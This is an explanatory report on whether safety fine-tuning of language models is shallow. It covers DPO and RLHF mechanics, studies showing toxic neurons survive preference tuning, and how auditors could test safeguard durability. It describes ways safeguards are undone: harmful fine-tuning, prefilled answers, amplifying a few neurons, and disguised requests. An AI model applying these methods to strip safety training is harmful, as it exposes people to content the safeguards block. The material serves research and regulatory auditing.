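# Whether safety fine-tuning of language models is shallow, and how a regulator could audit it

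## How safety fine-tuning works and what "shallow" means

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid producing harmful text. Developers do it after the model has learned from an enormous body of text, including toxic and dangerous material. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning changes what the model learned earlier. Those who think it changes little call the resulting safety "shallow", while a developer who claims otherwise calls it "deep" safety alignment. Each term covers several distinct claims, and evidence against one may have no bearing on another. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how the training works and what it acts on.

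### From base model to assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get higher probability. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with a question about Germany, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation.

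Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer a prompt instead of just continuing it. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and continues training the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, usually scoring only the answer tokens. For safety, some of the prompts are harmful requests paired with refusals.

Preference tuning usually follows. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give answers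 numerical scores that matched those rankings. Finally, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers now do much more than this. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains nine or more specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merges their skills into one model. Safety fine-tuning is one part of this process, so an auditor cannot assume that the developer has copies of the model from just before and just after that part to hand over.

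### The penalty for drifting, and DPO

Reinforcement learning can ruin a model. With nothing to restrain it, the model drifts towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, including nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

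where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (normally the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples answers from the tuned model, divides each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Identical models give zero. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time and the tuned model refuses it 90% of the time. If "refuse" and "comply" are the only two answers, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76.

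The best possible model under this goal has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, so the optimum is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose a refusal earns 4 points more than compliance. With $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^4$, about 55, so odds of 1 to 9 rise to roughly 6 to 1. With $\beta = 2$, the multiplier is only about 7, and the model still complies more often than not. Answers with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. No finite reward can reduce a probability to zero, so if the reference model could give a harmful answer, the ideal tuned model still can, even if only rarely.

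Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, and noticed that the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

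The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ consists of triples: a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ ("w" for winning) and the rejected answer $y_l$ ("l" for losing). $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over these triples. The term $g(y)$ measures how far tuning has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, rises compared with that of the rejected answer. As training succeeds, the quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, grows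 and each pair of answers has less effect on the weights. The factor that scales this effect is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4.

Training penalises departures from the reference model, so it tends to favour the smallest change that earns the reward. For safety, that change may be to open with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that once a model in RLHF nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely generates the harmful openings from which training could teach it to recover. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument that also covers SFT and DPO. A base model can already finish a refusal once someone has started it, and tokens that a model already predicts well produce little learning signal. Their proof assumes near-certain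 prediction, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were closer to one half. The argument therefore explains why later tokens tend to change less, but doesn't show that they stay unchanged.

There are limits to how far one can push this. KL divergence compares outputs, and a small change in outputs need not mean a small change in weights. Nor does everyone use the penalty: *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that set $\beta$ to zero. (Dropping it may matter less than one would expect, since Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning disturbed a model's existing abilities less than SFT did even without any explicit penalty.)

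### What the training acts on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient reference because it studies a small one, GPT-2 medium. The model converts each token into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. The vector passes through 24 layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns this total into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

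Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time, and its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. The product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i$ measures how well the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ matches the key. The function $f$ turns this match into a strength, and the neuron adds its value vector, scaled by that strength, to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such pairs in each layer, or 98,304 in all. A value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less, so a neuron may, for instance, promote insults. Training can stop it either by changing the value vector or by shifting the residual stream so that the key no longer matches. Lee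 and colleagues found that DPO reduces toxic text in the second way, which leaves the insult-promoting vector in place.

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-8 LoRA update trains 65,536 values instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share for a whole model below 1%. Training so few values makes it easier for a developer to add safety behaviour and for anyone else to train it away.

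### Measuring harm

Most studies report a harmful-response rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues, for example, put 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories to their models and had GPT-4 judge each answer. This rate counts a vague paragraph the same as a complete set of instructions. The StrongREJECT score instead rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it complies. If two models each give harmful answers to 10 requests in 100 and score zero on the rest, both have a harmful-response rate of 10%. But if one model's ten harmful answers score 0.9 each and the other's score 0.2, their average StrongREJECT scores across all 100 requests are 0.09 and 0.02.

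Both measures depend on the accuracy of the judge, which is usually another language model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of such judges, warns that they can rely on loose proxies for safety, such as whether the model refused. A judge that does this could overrate a shallow method, because refusal wording is what such a method would supply.

### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

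The suspicion that alignment changes little goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023). Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To support this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The hypothesis concerned style and helpfulness more than safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples involved toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of the 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

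In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether the idea extends to safety. They trained only the final matrix of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model to imitate the official chat model, leaving its layers unchanged. The resulting model matched the chat model's safety score on harmful requests. Its score on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14%, against 23% for the chat model. In this test, safety was more superficial than reasoning. But when they fine-tuned the same base model on a thousand well-chosen examples of helpfulness, as in LIMA, its answers to harmful requests became worse.

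The hypothesis has held up poorly as a claim about abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early experiments mostly tested chatbot style, and Lambert rejects the hypothesis outright for current models because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise scores on a range of reasoning tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the problem began with the lack of a precise definition. Some supporters pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters change, and others to prompts that change no weights. The term "shallow" also lacks a precise definition.

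### Five senses of "shallow"

In the narrowest sense, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment, safety is shallow if training has changed only the first words of an answer. In Lyu and colleagues' formal version, the tuned model matches the behavior in the safety data up to some early token, and beyond some later token its probabilities are almost the same as the base model's. A deep model can recover from a bad start. Testers check this with a prefill, which is text they place at the start of the answer for the model to continue.

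Safety can also depend on a very small part of the network, perhaps a few neurons or a single direction in the residual stream. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites earlier work that traced over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that results on refusal directions hold for the model families tested but do not establish a universal mechanism.

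A different criticism is that safety training suppresses an ability without removing it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about any safety training that begins only after pretraining. They also tested removal, using an artificial medical world they built. Deleting every mention of an unsafe outcome from the training text nearly eliminated harmful answers, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

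Safety fine-tuning can also be shallow in the sense that further training easily undoes it, whether or not the person doing the training intends to. Enough retraining will presumably defeat any safeguard, so this claim is meaningful only for a stated attack budget, which specifies the amount of data, training steps, computing power, and attempts allowed.

Safety may also fail in situations that training didn't cover. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model scored 100% on safety when the text stated the harmful aim directly, but scored lower when they had to piece it together from fragments. Refusal is even less adequate for software agents, which act as well as write. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that withholding a harmful text prevents the harm, but that a safe action needs limits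 on its scope, which a choice between acting and refusing cannot express.

Safety training can be shallow in one of these senses but not another. Suppose a developer sells an assistant to debt collectors and trains it never to write threatening letters. The training data include many answers that begin as a threat and turn into a refusal partway through. When a tester prefills the assistant's response with the first fifty words of a threatening letter, it breaks off and declines 98 times out of 100, so its safety training affects more than the first words of a response. A client then fine-tunes it on 500 polite letters to teach it the house style, and the rate of harmful responses to direct requests rises from 2% to 60%. Both results are correct, so the developer could publish only the first without saying anything false.

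Real models show the same kind of split. When Nguyen and colleagues applied SFT to Google's Gemma-2-9B, they found the causal effect on refusal spread fairly evenly over the components they examined, which counts as deep if "shallow" means relying on a few fragile weights. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 44% of the adversarially worded requests in WildJailbreak, a test set unlike its training data, compared with 59% for the base model. It also refused 36% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for the base model.

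## How preference tuning suppresses toxic text

When a model scores low on a toxicity test after training, the training may have removed its ability to write toxic text or only suppressed it. Finding out which requires comparing the model's internals before and after training, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2 medium. Later work on larger models supports their conclusion that DPO leaves the ability in place, but has overturned much of their account of how DPO suppresses toxic text.

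### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They ran 561,808 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 medium. They averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment's tokens and fitted a single vector whose dot product with this average predicts the label. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, so toxicity corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction in the model's 1,024-dimensional residual stream.

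They then looked for neurons that push the stream in that direction. They compared the probe with the value vectors of the MLP neurons by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and kept the 128 closest matches. One can check what such a neuron does by multiplying its value vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. Ignoring what later layers do with the neuron's output, the probability of token $w$ becomes

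$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp(\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\exp(m\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream, $\mathbf{e}_w$ the token's vector, $\mathbf{v}$ the neuron's value vector and $m$ its activation, meaning the strength with which it fires. If $m\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}$ equals 2, the neuron multiplies the token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. One neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Several others promote swear words or sexual terms.

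A probe can pick up a pattern that has no influence on what the model writes, so the team also tested whether subtracting the probe vector would make GPT-2's output less toxic. They used 1,199 prompts known to draw very toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The unmodified model averaged 0.453. Subtracting the probe vector from the last layer during generation lowered the average to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of one toxic neuron lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

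### What DPO changed

For DPO, the team built 24,576 pairs of continuations, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely one. To generate the rejected one, they used the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score was then 0.208, less than half its value before training, and perplexity was 23.3.

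DPO hardly changed the weights. Parameters throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before tuning. This included the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, which still promoted the same words when they fired, but fired less. Lee and colleagues traced the reduced firing to the residual stream. When they subtracted the original model's stream from the tuned model's on the same prompts, the differences pointed in a consistent direction. This offset reduced the stream's dot product with the toxic neurons' key vectors.

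Such small changes can do this because they add up across many coordinates. Suppose every entry of a key vector has size 0.1, and the stream shifts by only 0.01 in each of its 1,024 coordinates, always with the opposite sign to the key's entry. The product falls by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1.02. If it was 0.8 before, it is now −0.22, and GPT-2's activation function now gives a firing strength of −0.09 instead of 0.63.

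The offset came from changes to the value vectors of neurons in earlier layers. Training had moved most of these vectors in the direction opposite to the offset. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative strength instead of zero, so the neuron adds its value vector to the stream with the sign reversed. If training changes a value vector by $-\mathbf{d}$ and the neuron's strength is −0.1, the stream gains $0.1\,\mathbf{d}$. Thousands of inactive neurons can each contribute a little this way without any of them changing much.

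### Turning the toxicity back on

If the toxic neurons still work but don't fire, making them fire more easily should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues tested this by enlarging the key vectors of the seven neurons that best matched the probe, changing nothing else in the tuned model. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and perplexity did not get worse.

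This is strong evidence that the toxic neurons still worked after training, but much weaker evidence about how DPO reduced toxicity. Amplifying seven neurons could add enough toxicity to cancel a reduction that happened elsewhere in the network. Finding out where the reduction happened requires an experiment that runs in the other direction.

### Activation patching and the correction

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, ran that experiment on four models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). They used activation patching, which copies the activations of chosen neurons from one model into another and measures how the output changes. They ran the original model but replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their averages from the model after DPO. If DPO works by silencing those neurons, the patched model should produce almost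 as little toxic text as the tuned one.

Llama has about 459,000 neurons. Patching the 256 that best matched a toxicity probe lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. These neurons therefore account for 0.008 of the 0.255 total reduction, or about 3%. With only 1,199 prompts, a difference of 0.008 could be noise.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Original with all four groups patched |
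|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

These scores come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so the GPT-2 row can't be compared with the Perspective API figures. (For Mistral after DPO, the paper gives 0.191 in one table and 0.221 in another. Using 0.221 would make the share 18%.) Even in GPT-2 medium, for which Lee and colleagues devised the original explanation, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the effect.

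To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to toxicity, which is its activation times the component of its value vector along the toxic direction. The contribution can fall even in a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity. Suppose the vector's component along the toxic direction is −2 and the neuron's activation is −0.10. The neuron contributes +0.20. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the contribution falls to +0.10. The team sorted all the neurons whose contribution had fallen into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative.

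In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size and together contain 239,460 neurons, or 53% of the total. The contributions of the other 47% to toxicity increased. The fall in toxicity is the net effect of these largely offsetting changes.

The team patched the groups into Llama one after another, starting with the neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations, which are the natural candidates for suppression. Patching all of these roughly 61,000 neurons brought the score down to 0.488, no lower than patching 256 had. Adding a second group lowered it to 0.465, a third to 0.391, and the fourth to 0.278, or 85% of what DPO achieved. Each group's effect depends on which others are already patched, so it makes little sense to assign each its own share of the reduction.

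The four groups explain less about the mechanism than they seem to, because sorting neurons by two properties that can each be positive or negative always gives four groups. Yang and colleagues report that activations fell in the groups that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away. This pattern follows from how they chose the neurons. If a neuron's value vector barely changes and its contribution to toxicity falls, its activation has to move that way. It is also not very surprising that patching half of the network with changes selected for reducing toxicity reduces toxicity. Across all of Llama's neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation (0.001) with how toxic the neuron's value vector was, and the team describe the changes as largely random.

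Their last experiment avoids this circularity. Without using any post-DPO activations, they adjusted 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the neuron's value vector. In Llama this reduced toxicity to 0.241, the same level as DPO, though with some loss of text quality. Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to suppress toxicity, but the near-zero correlation suggests that DPO does not arrange its changes in the same orderly way.

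Lee and colleagues' claim that DPO leaves the toxic neurons intact still holds. In each of the four models, the value vectors after DPO had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. Their claim of a distributed offset also holds, and the offset is, if anything, more distributed than they thought. But the evidence contradicts the view that DPO works by switching off a few toxic neurons.

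"Toxic neuron" also may not be a well-defined category. Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe in GPT-2 with three directions, which roughly correspond to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning unrelated to safety. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter *b* in strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model can get these right by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding one. The team called such a thin addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

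Two findings suggest that this is what the models learned. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make a fine-tuned model count *a*s again, and a linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from its middle layers. These results held mainly when fine-tuning used a small learning rate, which is what developers usually choose. With a larger one, the old ability sometimes degraded.

A second experiment used models trained on children's stories, some of which had a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same rate as for a control model pretrained only on stories without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model put twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%.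 The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The first model had kept the ability to write twists in some form, which could not have been detected from the stories it wrote before this retraining.

The wrappers in the counting models were concentrated in a few neurons, whereas DPO spread its changes across all of GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's KL penalty explains the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it can make a large change in one place.

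That is a conjecture, and the penalty cannot be the only reason why safety fine-tuning changes so little. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with supervised safety training and a form of unlearning, neither of which had a KL penalty. All three made only minimal changes to the MLP weights. The study is also useful because it looks at refusal instead of swearing. It used an artificial language in which a request combines a task with an object, and the combination determines whether the request is safe. Safety training altered the weights so that unsafe requests fell into their null space, the set of inputs that a weight matrix turns into zero. The model therefore stopped processing requests that it classified as unsafe. Disguised requests produced activations close to those of safe ones, so the model still carried them out.

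The team checked these results on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing the base models with the official chat versions. The chat versions also had a lot of other training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. The results from the artificial language are cleaner evidence.

### Other models, other algorithms

If preference tuning suppresses toxicity without removing it, a little retraining should bring the toxicity back. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 and Gemma-2B in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, using the same set of paired continuations as Lee and colleagues. In GPT-2 medium, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224, and brief retraining on a few toxic examples raised it to 0.357, reversing 46% of the reduction. In Gemma-2B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.486 to 0.244,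 and retraining raised it to 0.304, reversing 25%. The prediction held in part, since toxicity returned quickly but not fully.

The paper also tests its own method, REPO, which trains the model until a second network can no longer tell the model's internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text. The same retraining undid 29% of REPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and 15% in Gemma-2B. REPO's effect is clearly harder to undo than DPO's, but it still falls some way short of the erasure the method is named for.

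*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the share of toxic outputs from 23% to about 15% when probes of the model's internal states were used to judge which answers were better. Freshly trained probes could still separate toxic from harmless text afterwards, ranking a random toxic example above a random harmless one at least 92% of the time, even though training against a probe might teach a model to hide what the probe detects. The model therefore still holds information about toxicity, but it may need this to recognise and avoid insults, so the result does not show that it can still write toxic text fluently.

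There is less evidence on algorithms other than DPO. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, to train a model in moral reasoning. The researchers then took the average difference between the activations of the trained and untrained models. Adding this one vector to the untrained model reproduced about 94% of the trained model's robustness to four kinds of attack, but was far less effective against a fifth kind, which relied on fiction. Much of PPO's effect, like DPO's, therefore amounted to an offset, but a single offset could not reproduce all of it.

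How uniform DPO's own offset is remains unclear. For a single next token, the DPO loss depends on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected token:

$$z_w - z_l = \mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_w-\mathbf{e}_l)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the final state of the residual stream, and $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{e}_l$ are the vectors of the two tokens. Lowering the loss pushes $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{e}_w-\mathbf{e}_l$. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that DPO adds nearly the same vector to every state, and reports that in Llama-2-7B most of the shifts had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 with their average. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out a gap in the argument, which is that different training pairs involve different tokens and so different directions. The measurement may still be right, but *D-STEER* is careless (it credits a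 well-known study of jailbreaks to the wrong authors), and an auditor should not rely on it.

All of the neuron-level studies of toxicity share some limits. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system. The studies started with base models that had no other safety training and taught them to continue a sentence politely, not to refuse a request. The toxicity they examined is mostly swearing and insults, which a model can produce one word at a time, so it makes sense to look for neurons that promote particular words. But dangerous technical help depends on knowledge and on many correct steps in a row, and there may be no small set of words whose suppression would prevent it.

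The training data are a further problem, because Lee and colleagues used their probe to generate the toxic half of each pair, and Yang and colleagues trained on the same pairs. DPO was therefore learning to avoid text that researchers had made toxic by pushing the model along the probe's direction. This makes it less surprising that the tuned models moved away from that direction than it would be if people had written the examples.

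### What an auditor can infer

A low toxicity score is evidence only of how a model behaves under the test conditions. GPT-2 medium scored 0.208 after DPO and 0.458 after a change to seven of its 98,304 neurons. A developer who submits only such scores has shown suppression at most. To show removal, the developer would need something like the story experiment, which compares the tuned model with a control model that never had the ability. If the tuned model relearns the ability no faster than the control learns it, removal is plausible. If it relearns much faster, the ability was never removed. Such a control is expensive to train for a large model, and a developer may not have one.

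A developer might instead offer internal evidence, for example that the neurons associated with toxic words no longer fire. Yang and colleagues found that those neurons accounted for only 3% of DPO's effect in Llama, so a regulator who knew they were inactive would still know almost nothing about what keeps the toxicity score down or how easily it could rise again.

Small weight changes alone are also not a good reason to fail a model, because they can be a by-product of the training schedule. Lee and colleagues trained for about 1,500 updates at a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so 1,500 updates in the same direction would move a weight by only about 0.0015. Typical weights in GPT-2 are more than ten times that size, so a cosine similarity above 0.99 was close to guaranteed, whatever happened to the model's behaviour.

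REPO is a more direct counterexample. It resisted retraining better than DPO, yet the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons kept a cosine similarity close to 1 under both methods. REPO did change the weights more across the whole network, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier work on unlearning that links larger changes to greater resistance. The total distance the weights have moved may therefore help an auditor decide which models to test hardest, but only the tests can show whether the safeguards hold.

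## Stating the developer's claim so that a test can refute it

A test can show that safeguards hold only if the developer has first said what they must withstand. An auditor cannot check the claim "Our model is deeply aligned" because no test result would contradict it. An audit therefore begins by getting the developer to replace that claim with one that a test could refute.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also puts this step first in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer turns rules for users into requirements on the safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. AISI also advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind and state their assumptions. These steps are useful, but a test also needs numbers.

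### The parts of a testable claim

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) points to the ratings that certifiers give to safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a language model needs to specify the behaviour that must persist, the people or events it must withstand, the attack budget, the measure of harm, the utility floor and the pass mark.

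The behaviour might be refusing harmful requests, lacking certain knowledge or avoiding harmful actions. It might have to withstand an accident, as when a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, or a deliberate attack. For accidents, the average over ordinary uses is informative. For attacks, the worst case matters more, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose 39 of 40 fine-tuning runs leave a model with a StrongREJECT score of 0.05 and one raises it to 0.90. The average is only 0.07, but an attacker who finds the method used in that one run can produce a harmful model.

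The budget matters because resistance can be strong or weak. Let $f(M_t)$ be the harmfulness of a model after $t$ steps of harmful training, where a step is one update of the weights, and let $\varphi$ be the highest acceptable value. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines strong resistance as $f(M_t)\le\varphi$ however long the training lasts. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance is the more realistic aim at present. For example, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

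If the claim sets a limit on training steps, it should also cover every shorter run. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured models every 100 steps during harmful training and found that the decline sometimes reversed for a while. A tester who measures only at the end may therefore miss the worst point.

The utility floor is needed because harmful training can badly damage a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B solely to maximize its StrongREJECT score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but be too incompetent to help anyone do harm. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value. Even with this limit, each of their 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack.

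The developer and auditor need to fix the measure and the pass mark before testing, because small choices can reverse a result. Qi and colleagues repeated a published test of RepNoise, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, with the same model, code and data. They changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them at random, and the defence failed. For the pass mark, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests the harmfulness of the original safety-tuned model before any attack. It also considers a laxer mark, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one, but does not count meeting that mark as a real defence.

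### Four settings

The tests that can refute a claim depend on what people can do to the model. Many people can only send it prompts, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). The developer controls the rest of the system and can filter requests and answers, ban accounts and patch weaknesses. The developer should therefore specify whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with these safeguards.

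Testers cannot try every prompt, because there are vastly more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst answer testers find is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the answers can get. Fine-tuning tests can help even when users will never be able to fine-tune the model. The team tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge from 65 versions of one Llama model, all trained to forget it. On 64 of them, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. On 60, it recovered at least as much as a separate set of AISI prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen.

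This suggests that a model that resists fine-tuning will usually resist prompts too, but an auditor should still run the prompt tests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning failed against malicious instructions combined with a prefill. Conversely, a model that fails under fine-tuning may still resist every prompt, so failing a fine-tuning test doesn't refute a claim that covers only prompts.

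Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies data and gets access to a tuned model without seeing the weights. The developer can inspect the data and retest the model before giving the customer access. A claim for this setting should cover both harmless training that accidentally weakens the safeguards and harmful training that a customer tries to get past the data checks.

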